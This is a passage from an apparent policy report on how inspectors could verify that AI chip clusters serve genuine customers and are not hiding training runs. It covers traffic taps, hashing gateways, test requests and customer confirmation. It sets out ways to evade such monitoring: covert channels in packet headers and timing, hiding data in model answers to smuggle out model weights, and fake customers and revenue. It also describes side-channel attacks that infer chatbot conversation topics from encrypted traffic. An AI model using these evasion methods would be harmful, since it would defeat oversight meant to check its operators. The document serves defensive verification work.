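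A session is a series of related requests, such as the turns of one conversation. Sessions are visible in traffic because the same customer comes back after a characteristic delay and the service can take much of the new request from its cache.

In 12 hours of R1 traffic, Xiang and colleagues identified 57,205 conversations containing 188,986 requests, almost a tenth of the total. They consider their method imprecise, partly because it misses conversations that began before the window or ended after it. Turns were typically about 100 seconds apart, roughly the time a person needs to read an answer and type a reply, although some gaps were very long.

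Repeat requests on Chutes came much faster. About half of the requests from the same user to the same model followed the previous one within a tenth of a second, and about 80 per cent within 10 seconds. The requests within a tenth of a second must largely come from programs sending several at once, since nobody can read and reply that quickly. Most requests took either nearly their entire prompt from the cache or almost none of it.

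The time to first token is the delay between sending a request and receiving the start of the answer. Nixon and colleagues found that it grows with prompt length and shrinks when the prompt is cached, most noticeably for long prompts. The total time depends mainly on answer length. These relations are more dependable than most of the patterns above because they follow from the computation. Prefill has to finish before the answer can start, and caching shortens prefill.

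An inspector with an ordinary account could send a long prompt, send it again a few seconds later and see whether the second answer starts sooner. If it does, that suggests a real serving system is answering, but doesn't show how many chips it uses. A slowdown at busy times might be better evidence of size. On Chutes, the slowest tenth of first tokens took much longer to arrive once a group of chips passed a certain load, especially for long prompts. If an operator claims to be full every afternoon but its answers never slow down, the inspector has reason to ask why, though an honest operator might keep spare chips and add them when demand rises.

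### What software agents change

A chatbot user sends a message and waits. A software agent sends the model a task, then runs each tool the model calls, such as a search or a code test, and returns the result, until the task is finished. One instruction from a person can therefore produce dozens of requests.

*Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) compares traffic from Microsoft's office products in the summer of 2026. The research agent called a model 9.4 times for each user message, and the chat product called one 2.5 times. The median session had 13 calls for the agent and 3 for chat. The agent took 80 per cent of its input from the cache, and chat took 27 per cent. The median pause between calls was between 6 and 10 seconds for both, because the chat product also uses tools. An inspector therefore couldn't separate them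 by pauses alone.

Coding agents use even more input per output token. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in their daily work. The median call reused about 119,000 tokens of earlier context, added 875 new ones and produced 214. The whole trace had about 290 input tokens for every output token, compared with 14 on Chutes and 3.6 on the day of traffic DeepSeek published. The developers were researchers who build such systems, so they may be heavier users than most, but other evidence also suggests that coding agents use far more input than output.

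These ratios affect whether the uplink carries more bytes in or out. If plain text takes four bytes per token and a streamed answer takes 250, as above, and every call resends the whole history, DeepSeek's mix would send out about 17 times as many bytes as it took in. The median call in the coding trace would bring in about 9 times as many bytes as it sent out. An inspector who expected every customer service to send out more than it receives would therefore be wrong about a coding service.

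Uplink traffic also depends on where the agent runs. A coding agent normally runs on the developer's machine, so every call crosses the uplink. If a research agent like Microsoft's ran in the same building as the chips, the user's question, any outside searches and the finished report would cross the uplink, but most model calls would stay inside. An operator could therefore blame low traffic on the agent's location, as it could on hidden reasoning.

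Agent traffic still roughly follows human hours. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports that, in 24-hour traces of three deployed agents, sessions spent far more time idle than working, partly because the agents waited for people to think or give approval. *SMetric* (2026) describes two clusters that serve a paid coding agent on Alibaba's Bailian platform, and gives 10:00 to 12:00 on a Friday in May 2026 as peak hours. Each cluster has at least thousands of accelerators and is one of many behind the same product, so an operator's claim that a cluster of that size serves a single coding tool could be true.

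### Drift over a year

The Chutes trace is the only one of the three long enough to show how a service changes over a year. The median answer length fell from a few hundred tokens to under a hundred. Users came back sooner towards early 2026, and fewer requests used streaming. Nixon and colleagues link the faster returns to the growing use of agents. Agents would also shorten answers, because each tool call ends the model's turn.

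The trend in prompt length is less clear. Nixon and colleagues summarise the year as a shift towards longer inputs, but in their monthly figures the median input stays in the thousands of tokens all year. Newer users typically send longer prompts than people who joined earlier.

The mix of models also changed, as DeepSeek's older models dominated the early months and then lost ground to newer ones. The number of models in use each day rose from under 100 to more than 400 before falling back. Compared with a profile of normal traffic from spring 2025, the same honest platform would have looked suspicious a year later because its answers were shorter and demand had shifted to other models. Inspectors would need new reference traces, perhaps every few months, and the companies that could supply them are the ones being inspected.

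### Work that nobody is waiting for

Everything so far assumes that a person or program wants an answer soon, which isn't true of batch work. For example, a company may want a model to summarise a million documents by morning and not care which it finishes first. *Shift Parallelism* (Hidayetoglu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes both kinds of request at Snowflake, a data company. Interactive requests arrive one or a few at a time and the delay matters to the user, while batch requests arrive in thousands or millions at once and only the total rate of processing matters. A cluster that handles both has very bursty traffic.

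Hidayetoglu and colleagues give no measured distributions for batch work, so an inspector has little to compare it with. Batch work is also the lawful service that looks most like training from outside, because it can run all night, doesn't need quick answers and may have only one customer. An operator could declare it to excuse the absence of almost every pattern in this section. But the documents still have to come in and the summaries go out, so the volume test applies in full, and a job of that size should have a customer who can describe it.

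### What each declared service should show

Relationships between measurements are more reliable than the individual values. Longer prompts delay the first token on any service, but total volume, burstiness and the choice of models can all change within weeks for innocent reasons. Individual values are useful mainly when they differ by a factor of ten or more, as the ratio of input to output does between a coding agent and DeepSeek's mixed service.

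| Feature | Consumer chatbot | Programming interface | Coding agent | Overnight batch | Stable enough to test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily and weekly cycle | clear if users share a time zone | daytime and weekday peaks; faint if customers are worldwide | peak in working hours | none needed; follows the jobs | yes, on total traffic, once the operator has declared where its customers are |
| Burstiness (CV of gaps) | about 1 | often above 1, changes within days | runs of calls, then long pauses | very high when a job arrives | no, except for values near 0 |
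| Input tokens per output token | low (3.6 on DeepSeek's mixed service) | about 14 on Chutes | about 290, mostly from cache | depends on the job | yes, for large differences, against a recent trace |
| Time before the same customer returns | about 100 seconds between turns; seconds if the chatbot uses tools | from under a second to minutes | seconds during a task, longer while a person thinks | no typical value | partly: it separates people from programs, but chat with tools looks like an agent |
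| Time to first token | short; longer for long prompts | short for interactive customers | short for its length, thanks to the cache | irrelevant | yes, with test requests, but it says little about size |
| Share of the largest clients | probably small | very large (29 of 2,412 clients sent 90 per cent) | a few heavy users | one or a few customers | only if someone outside can confirm who the clients are |

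## Where can inspectors see the traffic?

The measurements in the last two sections come from the companies that run the services. To test an operator's claim, an inspector needs readings that the operator can't edit, taken somewhere between the chips and the customers. Measuring at the building covers the right chips, but it requires the operator's consent and brings the inspector close to the operator's secrets. Measuring further out requires less consent, but the readings cover a whole service, which may run in dozens of buildings.

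### Taps on the uplinks

A data centre's uplinks run over a few optical fibres, and an inspector can tap each one. A passive tap is a glass splitter that sends part of the light down a second fibre. An active tap receives each packet and sends it on. Cankaya prefers active taps for uplinks because customers won't notice a few milliseconds of delay and an active tap can remove hidden messages.

The tap doesn't need to store the traffic that passes through it. For each group of packets, it computes a hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters the data and that nobody can convert back into the data. The inspector receives the hashes and the operator keeps the data. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the data behind them. The operator fails the check if it can't find the data or if the data doesn't match its hash.

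If the inspector holds only hashes of the traffic records, customers' conversations and business secrets stay with the operator. The inspector loses little, since the operator can't later change those records undetected.

The inspector also needs to know when the data passed. In Cankaya's first design, the tap attaches the time to each hash. Cankaya drops the timestamp in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* because the last digits of a precise time could carry a hidden message. Instead, the operator and the inspector each record when a hash arrives, which is easily accurate enough to show a daily cycle in traffic.

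An appendix by Cankaya and colleagues shows how the operator would find the data behind a hash. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token, and the cluster sends answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash starts at token 31. The operator records this in a table. When the inspector asks about the first hash, the operator sends both prompts and both answers to a checking facility, a small isolated cluster that both sides monitor. The facility rebuilds the 150 packets and compares the hashes. (Whether the declared model wrote those answers is a question for recomputation.)

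A modest number of random checks is enough to find false records. If a fraction p of the records is false, k checks find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 3,200 checks, an inspector has a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator that falsified one record in 1,000, however busy the cluster is. But the checks would miss a secret job that sent nothing out, because it would leave no false records.

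Similar equipment is already in use. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange, uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic, under financial rules that require such evidence. About 100 American telecoms providers have installed one company's passive probe for lawful interception. In both cases, a single authority has power over the firms it monitors, whereas two rival states would each suspect the other's equipment.

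### What the taps cost

Cankaya estimates that uplink taps would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the facility's cost. He multiplies his figure of 600 Gb/s for 200,000 chips by 100, in case the building exchanges far more data than the answers it sends to customers. Handling that much traffic would take about 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, for a total of $885,000. He compares this with xAI's Colossus 1, a data centre that uses the same server design and cost about $9.3 billion, according to the research group Epoch AI.

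The estimate covers only parts. It leaves out the guards, cameras and inspections needed to stop an operator from running another cable past the tap, and these could easily cost more than the taps. The factor of 100 is also a guess, and in *A System Overview* Cankaya lists the actual mix of traffic at a data centre's edge as an open question. Backups, software updates and staff sessions use the same fibres as customers' requests, so an inspector who only counted bytes would attribute all the traffic to customers.

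The operator's storage would probably cost more than the taps. Cankaya and colleagues assume 100,000 chips that together stream 200 million tokens per second, at 200 bytes per token. Storing a year of that traffic would take 1,260 petabytes (1.26 billion gigabytes), or about €22.5 million worth of hard drives. They call this an upper bound, because compression and leaner packaging could cut it by orders of magnitude.

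However, their estimate ignores prompts. They argue that the packaging around streamed answers would take up about ten times as much space as prompts, even if prompts had 20 times as many tokens as answers, but they count each token as one byte. At four bytes per token, the packaging would take up only 2.5 times as much space. In the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, with 290 input tokens for each output token, the prompts would need almost six times as much space as the streamed answers. Much of the prompt text is the same history sent repeatedly, so the operator could store it once.

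### Using the hashes to count tokens

Hash logs could also help with the volume test, though this is an inference and not part of Cankaya's designs. If each hash covers a fixed number of packets, the rate of hashes shows how much traffic is passing. But that rate alone is as misleading as a byte count. With 100 packets per hash, 10,000 chips running at DeepSeek's rate would generate about 107,000 hashes per second if they streamed one token per packet, but only about 500 per second if they sent each answer whole.

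The random checks can correct for this. Each time the checking facility opens a hash, it could report how many tokens the data contains and whether they belong to a customer's request or a backup, without revealing any text. The inspector could then multiply the average number of tokens per hash by the number of hashes to estimate the total number of tokens on the uplink, which is the count needed for the volume test.

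### The gateway design

A tap that both sides can accept has to address the inspector's fear that the operator will hide messages in the traffic and the operator's fear that the inspector's tap will leak secrets. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026 is designed so that neither side has to trust the other's electronics.

An operator could send a message through the packet header fields that computers normally fill with arbitrary numbers, so the gateway overwrites these fields with random values. To produce these values, the operator and the inspector each supply a device that generates numbers and commits to them before receiving the other's. The gateway combines the two sets, so neither side can choose the result. It then holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could also carry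 a message.

The hashes travel to the inspector on a single fibre. A glass splitter gives the operator an identical copy, which the operator can use to recompute every hash and confirm that nothing else is leaving. The operator's device passes the hashes on at regular intervals so that the inspector's equipment can't signal through their timing. A second splitter lets the inspector check that the operator hasn't changed the hashes. Both sides therefore need to trust the optical parts, which have no logic to tamper with.

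Hashes can still leak secrets if they cover too little text. A model's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens, so if each hash covered one token in an otherwise predictable packet, the inspector could compute every possible hash in advance and read every answer. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a chip as fast as those that mine Bitcoin could guess about seven tokens of meaningful text within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet or computing each hash over more packets, which eliminates the problem at 100 packets per hash.

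The fixed release schedule also hides the short gaps between requests, which determine burstiness. In the earlier example of a cluster that writes 0.4 trillion tokens a day, a request arrives about every 0.09 milliseconds, while the gateway might hold packets for 10 milliseconds. An inspector could still see the daily cycle but would need the request times in the operator's records to measure burstiness.

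Some problems remain unsolved:

- The design assumes the gateway is the only way out. Radio signals, power lines and undeclared cables are left to physical security.
- An operator can hide data in the model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues put this at about 0.1 bits per token even when the inspector recomputes the answers. With 200,000 busy chips, that is enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days, if the operator controls every answer.
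- The gateway doesn't restrict what comes in, because customers' prompts can contain anything.
- Nobody has built the whole device. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, whereas 10,000 chips streaming one token at a time would send about 21 Gb/s. Another group has built equipment that cleans packet headers at 100 Gb/s, so speed may be the easier part.

The operator also has a commercial worry, because all its customers' traffic has to pass through the inspector's gateway. If the gateway failed, a 10,000-chip cluster could lose up to about $3 million a day, based on the revenue ceiling calculated earlier. Cankaya proposes redundant hardware, and passive taps on both sides of the gateway so that the operator can check that it isn't editing customers' requests.

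### The service and the building

A request typed into a chatbot goes first to the provider's front end, machines that are often near the user. The front end decrypts the request and passes it to a cluster of AI chips with spare capacity. A large platform such as Alibaba's has many clusters to choose from.

A busy service therefore proves little about any one building. Suppose an assistant app runs on 20 equal clusters, each 70 per cent busy. The operator takes one cluster for a secret training run and moves its requests to the other 19, which are then 74 per cent busy. Usage and revenue stay the same and answers arrive about as quickly, so an inspector who studied only the app would find nothing wrong.

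Cankaya says the traffic is often already readable when it reaches the building, because the front end has removed TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic. Cankaya and colleagues instead say that it typically arrives encrypted again with the operator's own keys, and that a machine inside the building decrypts it. Practice probably varies between operators. An operator that holds the keys can give them to the checking facility after a session ends. But if the hardware hides the keys even from the building's owner, as Nvidia's "confidential computing" does, nobody could decrypt the recorded data later.

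Uplink traffic also doesn't show which chips inside the building produced it. In *A System Overview*, Cankaya suggests putting taps around units as small as a few hundred chips. Inspectors running a consistency test could then see which units serve customers and which carry little traffic. The taps would also catch a training run spread over many units, because the chips would have to exchange data through them. This protection weakens as racks grow. Cankaya thinks a planned rack of 576 Nvidia processors could train a model at today's frontier without sending intermediate results outside the rack.

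Taps on the internal networks would address this more directly. Baker and colleagues describe a tap layer that intercepts data passing between chips. Cankaya estimates that tapping the storage network would add 0.3 to 0.5 per cent to the facility's cost, and tapping the optical links between chips 0.2 to 1.5 per cent. That is at least 20 times his estimate for tapping the uplinks. The taps between chips would also record only random samples.

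### Measuring the service from outside

Without access to the building, an inspector can still measure the service, using data that other companies already hold.

| Source | What it counts | Who controls it | Main error for a single cluster | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet providers and exchange points | packets, usually a sample, by network address | telecoms companies, some of which must obey the operator's government | the address may be the front end's, and large operators carry traffic onward on their own lines | who uses the service, and when |
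| Domain-name lookups | how often devices ask for the service's network address | companies that run lookup servers | one lookup can precede one request or thousands | which services people use, if the records identify them |
| Public rankings, such as Cloudflare Radar | a service's position relative to others | the company that publishes them | a position is not a volume | almost nothing |
| App and web panels | use by people who agreed to be tracked | market-research companies | they miss requests sent by programs | the panel members' habits |
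| Outage reports | complaints from users | the website that collects them | other clusters can take over without anyone noticing | almost nothing |

Most of these errors come from what the source counts, so a larger sample wouldn't fix them. Suppose an internet provider records one packet in 1,000. A service that streams 10.7 million packets per second would produce 10,700 records per second, and the sampling error would be tiny. But the records would show only the front end's address, not which building computed the answers.

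Lookups have a different problem. A device remembers a service's address and looks it up again only when the record expires, so the number of lookups doesn't show how many requests the device sent. If the record lasts five minutes, a person who sends one message in that time triggers one lookup, and so does a coding agent that sends 30 requests. Cloudflare bases its ranking of websites on queries to its public lookup server, so the ranking has this problem too.

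Panels work best for consumer apps. If 1 per cent of a 100,000-person panel uses an assistant, the estimated number of users has a sampling error of about 6 per cent either way. That precision doesn't help with a service that sells mainly to developers, because a few large clients can send most of the requests, and a panel of ordinary people would probably include none of them.

Even so, these sources can refute a claim. If an operator says that 10,000 chips serve an assistant for the general public, the assistant should appear in panels and rankings. If it doesn't, the operator should explain why. One possible reason is that it sells the service to other companies, which offer it under their own names. Outage reports could test a narrower claim. If the operator says that one building runs the whole service, users should start complaining within minutes when that building shuts down.

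A state could also use its own intelligence services. Baker and colleagues count national intelligence, including intercepted signals, as one of their six layers of verification. A state may be able to gather intelligence without anyone's cooperation, but other countries can't easily check its findings. Intelligence gathering is also the most hostile way to collect traffic data, and it can reveal a great deal about customers even when they use encryption.

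### What encrypted traffic reveals

TLS hides the content of a message but not its size, because the encrypted version is longer than the original by a constant amount. When a service streams one token per packet, anyone watching the connection can work out how many characters each token has. Weiss and colleagues used this to reconstruct answers without breaking the encryption, by training a language model to write plausible sentences that fit the observed sequence of token lengths (*What Was Your Prompt?*, as described in *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or, 2025).

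McDonald and Bar Or, of Microsoft, tested whether an observer could identify a conversation's topic from only the sizes and arrival times of its encrypted packets. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers on the packet data and scored them on how well they found the target conversations without false alarms. Guessing would score about 50 per cent. The classifiers scored above 98 per cent for 17 of the 28 models. They scored 82 to 84 per cent for Google's Gemini models and 71 to 78 per cent for Amazon's Nova models, perhaps because those services send more tokens in each packet.

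Their most alarming claim is less certain. They project that, for 17 models, an observer could find 5 to 20 per cent of the conversations about the target topic with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 were about it. But they tested this on at most 11,716 unrelated questions, too few to rule out a false alarm rate of one in 11,716. At that rate, if an observer found a tenth of the target conversations, about nine in ten of the alarms would be false.

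Providers have begun to defend against these attacks by adding filler so that packages vary less in size, or by putting several tokens in each package. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined seven common ways of deploying a chatbot and found full defences in only one. In medical and legal applications, its attack identified the topic with about 90 per cent accuracy and recovered on average about 70 per cent of the information in each conversation. The attacker first uses the same service as an ordinary customer, records the traffic from its own questions, and then looks for similar patterns in other people's traffic.

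An inspector could use the same signals to estimate output tokens by counting the packages in each stream. The timing may also help identify the model. *NetEcho* cites work by Alhazbi and colleagues, who found that different models have stable patterns in the time between tokens. An inspector could compare the observed timing with the declared model's pattern.

These methods work best on the connection between a customer and the front end, but that connection reveals little about any one building. Between the front end and the building, the operator may bundle many customers' data together, which makes individual packages much harder to distinguish. The defences also prevent the inspector from getting a count. An honest operator that adds filler to protect its users looks the same as a dishonest one that adds it to hide missing customers.

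An inspector who records only packet sizes and times can still learn what people are asking about, so privacy depends on what the tap gives the inspector. In Cankaya's first design, the inspector gets hashes and packet headers, which include addresses and usually lengths. In the later gateway design, the inspector gets only hashes. If each hash covers 100 packets from many customers, the inspector can't see the size of any single packet, so the later design protects the public's privacy much better.

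### Sending test requests

An inspector can also become a customer. The method below is an inference from how the hash logs work, and Cankaya and colleagues don't propose it.

The inspector buys accounts through ordinary channels, in several countries and under different names. At random times, it sends requests that each contain a marker nobody could guess, such as an invented order number in an otherwise normal question, and it keeps the answers. The inspector reveals the markers only after it has the cluster's hashes. The operator then has to say which of the marked requests this cluster handled and produce the data behind the matching hashes. The checking facility confirms that the data contains the marker and the answer, and that the hashes arrived at the right time.

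Suppose the operator claims that the cluster handles 40 per cent of the service's requests, and the inspector sends 400. About 160 should appear in the log, and random variation would usually put the number between 141 and 179. If only 40 appear, the claim is false, at least for customers like the inspector. Twenty requests are enough to detect a complete absence, since the chance that they would all miss such a cluster is about 0.004 per cent. If the cluster is one of 100 sites that share requests equally, the inspector needs about 300 requests for a 95 per cent chance that at least one reaches it. At DeepSeek's list prices and the average request size on Chutes, 400 requests cost less than $2, so nearly all the expense is in setting up accounts that look ordinary.

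A match shows that a real request entered this building and that the answer left it. It also shows that the operator's records are good enough to find one request among millions. If the cluster had forwarded the request to another site, the copy would also have crossed the uplink and appeared in the log, provided the taps cover every exit.

A match doesn't show how many chips were serving customers. A few hundred chips could answer every test request while the rest of the cluster trained a model. A match also doesn't show that anyone else's requests are genuine. If the operator recognised the inspector's accounts, it could send their requests to the declared cluster and everyone else's elsewhere.

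An operator that can't recognise the inspector can still mislead it about how much of the service's traffic the declared cluster handles, because the inspector will probably behave like a small customer. Suppose small customers send 10 per cent of the service's requests and a few large ones send the rest. The operator could route 40 per cent of the small customers' requests to the declared cluster and none of the large customers'. The test would show the claimed 40 per cent, although the cluster handled only 4 per cent of all requests.

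## How can inspectors check that the customers exist?

A test request can show that one genuine request reached the building, but not who sent the others. The operator could generate most of the traffic itself, using scripts that log in as fake customers. To rule that out, the inspector has to contact the customers. Financial auditors face a similar problem when a company claims that buyers owe it money, and they handle it by asking the buyers, a procedure called external confirmation.

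### The auditor's method

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies in the United States. Under its *AS 2310* (2023), the auditor, not the company under audit, chooses which items to check, writes to the customers and receives their replies directly. The PCAOB replaced an older standard partly because its inspectors kept finding faults in such confirmations and it had punished auditors who lost control of the process (Federal Register, 2023).

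Much of the standard would carry over to an AI service. A reply from an address other than the one the auditor wrote to is a sign of tampering. Auditors may get better evidence from a form on which the customer fills in the amount than from one on which the customer confirms a stated figure. An inspector would therefore ask "How many tokens did you use in March?" without suggesting a number, though fewer customers will answer. Auditors also get much weaker evidence from letters that customers need to answer only if something is wrong, since an invented customer won't reply.

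The inspector needs a way to reach customers that the operator didn't supply, because a dishonest operator can list addresses that it controls. For a business, the inspector can look up the company in a public register and call its main number. Private individuals are harder to reach. A card company or app store could forward the inspector's letter, but the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, tells auditors not to use an intermediary whose controls the audited company can override, and the same caution would apply to inspectors.

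The choice of customers can start from the traffic. For each hash that the inspector checks at random, the operator also has to name the customer behind it. This ties every name to data that left the building, which a list of names does not. The inspector can then compare several records:

| Record | Who holds it besides the operator | What it adds | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | the customer | someone agreed to buy | no evidence of use; small customers only accept standard terms |
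| Payments | banks and card companies | who paid, when and how much | the operator may have supplied the money |
| Tax filings | the tax authority | under a value-added tax, buyer and seller both report the sale | a state operator controls the authority |
| Support tickets | the customer's mailbox | complaints about particular faults on particular days | many customers never complain, and a model can write tickets |
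| Usage logs | the customer | request times and token counts | many customers keep none |

Usage logs are the most valuable records because they measure the computing as well as showing that the customer relationship exists. If a customer's log shows 12,000 requests between two and three o'clock on a given afternoon, the operator should be able to produce the same 12,000 requests from the data used to compute that hour's hashes.

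### How many customers to contact

Inspectors can contact a random sample of the customers. If 10 per cent are invented and every genuine one replies, the chance that a sample of 30 contains only genuine customers is 0.9^30, or about 4 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one invented customer, inspectors need to contact 59 if 5 per cent are invented and 299 if 1 per cent are.

Contacting 30 customers would expose a mostly fictitious customer base, but that may be too few for an AI agreement. If invented customers hide a tenth of a 10,000-chip cluster, those 1,000 chips could reach the training limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues in about 12 days. If only 100 chips are hidden, reaching the limit would take about four months.

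The inspector should also sample by token rather than by account. Suppose a service has 25,000 accounts, and ten invented ones supposedly use 60 per cent of the tokens. A random sample of thirty accounts would miss all ten about 99 per cent of the time. If the inspector instead draws five tokens at random and traces each to its account, the chance of missing all ten invented accounts is 0.4^5, or about 1 per cent. Auditors do the same when they give larger invoices a higher chance of selection.

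This arithmetic only works if customers reply, and many won't. If inspectors ignore missing replies, a cheating provider can escape detection by inventing customers who never answer. The PCAOB expects auditors to follow up and, if that fails, to look for other evidence, such as later payments or a signed contract.

A low reply rate can itself be evidence of invented customers, but mainly when the fraud is large. Suppose 40 per cent of genuine customers answer an inspector's letter. If a tenth of the customers are invented and never reply, the rate falls to 36 per cent. Telling 36 per cent from 40 per cent takes about 900 letters, for a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detection. The inspector would also need to know the normal rate for a similar service. If nine in ten customers are invented, the rate falls to 4 per cent, and a few dozen letters are enough.

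### Frank: customers who had never signed up

Frank was a start-up that helped American students fill in the federal financial aid form. In 2021 its founder, Charlie Javice, told JPMorgan Chase that Frank had 4.25 million users, meaning people who had opened an account and given a name, email address and phone number. Frank had about 300,000 such users. The bank bought the company for $175 million. A jury convicted Javice and her colleague Olivier Amar of fraud in March 2025, and a judge sentenced her to 85 months in prison that September (*Startup CEO Charlie Javice Sentenced To 85 Months In Prison*, U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2025).

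JPMorgan checked the number before it paid. On 1 August 2021 it asked how many accounts existed and how complete they were. Javice objected that Frank's terms of service prevented her from sharing the data, so the two sides agreed to have an outside company examine the file. The same office's criminal complaint, *United States of America v. Charlie Javice* (2023), describes what she did next. She asked Frank's director of engineering to generate a larger, artificial list from the real one, and he refused. She then hired a data scientist, told him that 142,000 real records were a sample of about four million, and had an artificial list within about three days. The outside company received the file on 5 August and reported the same day that it contained 4,265,085 unique accounts. It had been told to count the records and the filled-in fields, and neither side had asked it to check whether the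 people were real.

So the bank compared Frank's claim with a file that Frank had made to match it. Under the privacy terms, JPMorgan had also let Frank replace email and street addresses with random identifiers, which removed the easiest ways of contacting anyone on the list. In its lawsuit, JPMorgan Chase (2022) alleges that the data scientist had warned Javice that invented email addresses would look fake, and that she then chose to use identifiers instead.

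Javice and Amar had also bought the details of 4.5 million real college students for about $105,000, or a little over two cents each. When JPMorgan's marketing staff asked for the customer file in January 2022, the first file they received came from this purchase. It had 1,048,575 records, and a team member pointed out that this is exactly how many rows fit in an Excel sheet below the header.

JPMorgan then sent test emails to 400,000 of the supposed customers. By its account, 28 per cent were delivered, compared with the usual 99 per cent, and recipients opened 1.1 per cent of those, compared with the usual 30 per cent. Recipients therefore opened about 1,200 emails, compared with about 119,000 at the bank's normal rates. This result led the bank to search Frank's records, where it found the invented list and the purchased one. Fortune (2025) also traces the discovery to the emails.

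A much smaller test would have worked before the sale. Only about 7 per cent of the claimed users were real, so two names drawn at random would both have belonged to genuine customers about once in 200 tries. The bank would have had to check that each person had used Frank, not just that the person existed, because most of the students on the purchased list were presumably real people who had never used it.

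Javice also needed just four days to finish the file after the bank's request. An inspector could keep an operator from adding names after a request by having it deposit a hash of its customer list every month, before anyone knows when the next check will come.

### Luckin: buyers who would have confirmed

Unlike Frank's false customers, those of Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, could have answered a letter. The American securities regulator, the SEC (2020), charged Luckin with fabricating more than $300 million of retail sales between April 2019 and January 2020, using related parties to make false purchases through three schemes. According to Accounting Today's summary of the complaint, staff hid the fraud by inflating expenses by more than $190 million, creating a fake operations database and altering accounting and bank records. Luckin paid a $180 million penalty without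 admitting or denying wrongdoing (Bray, *Luckin Coffee to pay US$180 million to settle SEC charges*).

Outsiders had found the gap by watching the shops. In January 2020 the investment firm Muddy Waters, which stood to profit if Luckin's shares fell, published an anonymous report based on the work of about 1,500 people, mostly part-time. They filmed shops for 981 full days of trading, about 11,000 hours, and counted the customers and the items they carried out. They found an average of 263 items per shop per day, while Luckin's forecast for that quarter implied about 495. They also collected more than 25,000 receipts, which showed fewer items per order and lower prices than Luckin reported.

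The report also found that the order numbers on Luckin's receipts skipped ahead during the day. An outsider who bought one coffee at opening time and another at closing time, then subtracted the order numbers, would have overestimated how many orders the shop took. The film was better evidence because Luckin didn't control the cameras.

Luckin denied the report, but in early April it announced that its chief operating officer and other staff had fabricated up to 2.2 billion yuan (about $310 million) of sales, according to Shine's *Luckin Coffee to pay US$180m penalty to settle accounting fraud charges*. Its auditors had also found false transactions during the annual audit, so the cameras may not have been decisive.

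If an auditor had written to Luckin's related parties, they would probably have confirmed their purchases, but they could not have supplied people walking out of shops with coffee. For an AI service, the equivalent of filming the shops is counting tokens on the customer's side, which is much harder because nobody can watch a customer's computer from the street. An inspector who suspects that buyers are related to the provider would have to visit them and ask what they did with the answers.

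### What revenue can prove

Payments are harder to fake than a customer list, but Luckin's false sales show how an operator can fake them. The operator gives money to an accomplice, who spends it on the service. The operator then records the money as revenue and invents expenses to account for the original payment. It loses only the taxes and fees.

A government that wanted a secret training run may be able to afford that loss. At DeepSeek's list prices, a full cluster of 10,000 chips would earn at most about $3.1 million a day. Assuming that moving the money costs 3 per cent, the operator could fake all of that revenue for about $93,000 a day. Renting the same chips at $2 an hour would cost $480,000 a day, so faking the revenue would add about a fifth to the cost of the computing.

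The PCAOB's rules already require auditors to presume a risk of fraud in how a company reports revenue. For a consistency test, the inspector should trace a sample of payments back at least one step to see whether the payer's money came from its own business. Payments from unrelated firms abroad, made through banks that the operator can't influence, are the best evidence that the customers exist.

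Free credits are another innocent reason for low revenue. The identity-software company Okta, in a 2026 article on the grey market for AI accounts, says Anthropic offers start-ups $25,000 to $100,000 in free credits and Google offers up to $350,000. A customer using such credits could keep many chips busy without paying anything.

### Resellers, routers and large clients

Random sampling helps little if one client sends most of the requests, which production traces suggest is common. The inspector then has to examine that client in full. If the client runs an app, the inspector can treat it as a second operator and sample its users. Some users probably also spread their traffic over several accounts, so thirty confirmed accounts could belong to far fewer people.

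Some intermediaries will refuse to open their records. Okta describes a service called Poison Claude, which sells access to Anthropic's models at 5 to 15 per cent of the official price. It pools accounts that have sign-up bonuses and sends each buyer's request through one of them. A configuration error revealed that it had 881 users, 872 of them active. The cloud company that gave out the bonuses would see only the pooled accounts, possibly under false names. An inspector who wrote to those names might get no answer, even though real people had sent the requests.

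Even honest operators will have some fake customers created by other people, so an inspector can't treat a single false name as proof of cheating. At one AI video company, Okta counted more than 105,000 automated registration attempts between June 2023 and July 2026, from only 251 network addresses. Sampling customers by usage also helps here, because most of these accounts probably use few tokens each. If an operator did sell half of its tokens to resellers using false names, it would have trouble proving it, and the inspector would have to count that half as unexplained.

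A reseller's end users can also be wrong about which model they bought. Okta warns that some resellers advertise a leading model and supply a cheaper one, so a user's report of having used the declared model is weak evidence.

### Customers who would vouch for the operator

Confirmation from domestic customers is weak evidence when a state runs or controls the operator. The PCAOB asks auditors to consider whether the person replying has a reason to mislead, and to use other evidence if nobody unbiased is available. But if a state-owned bank confirms that it uses a state-run AI service, the state may also control all the other evidence.

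An inspector can get a lower bound on how much of a cluster serves real customers by counting only customers with no ties to the operator. Suppose a full cluster of 10,000 chips gets 30 per cent of its work from foreign companies with no such ties, and a sample of those companies confirms it. That accounts for about 3,000 chips. The companies' replies don't show whether the operator's claim about the other 7,000 is true.

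Inspectors could also visit customers. A state hospital that supposedly sends a million requests a day should have staff who use the system and equipment that sends the requests. A state can stage one such hospital for a visit, but staging fifty that the inspector chose at short notice would involve many people who might reveal the deception.

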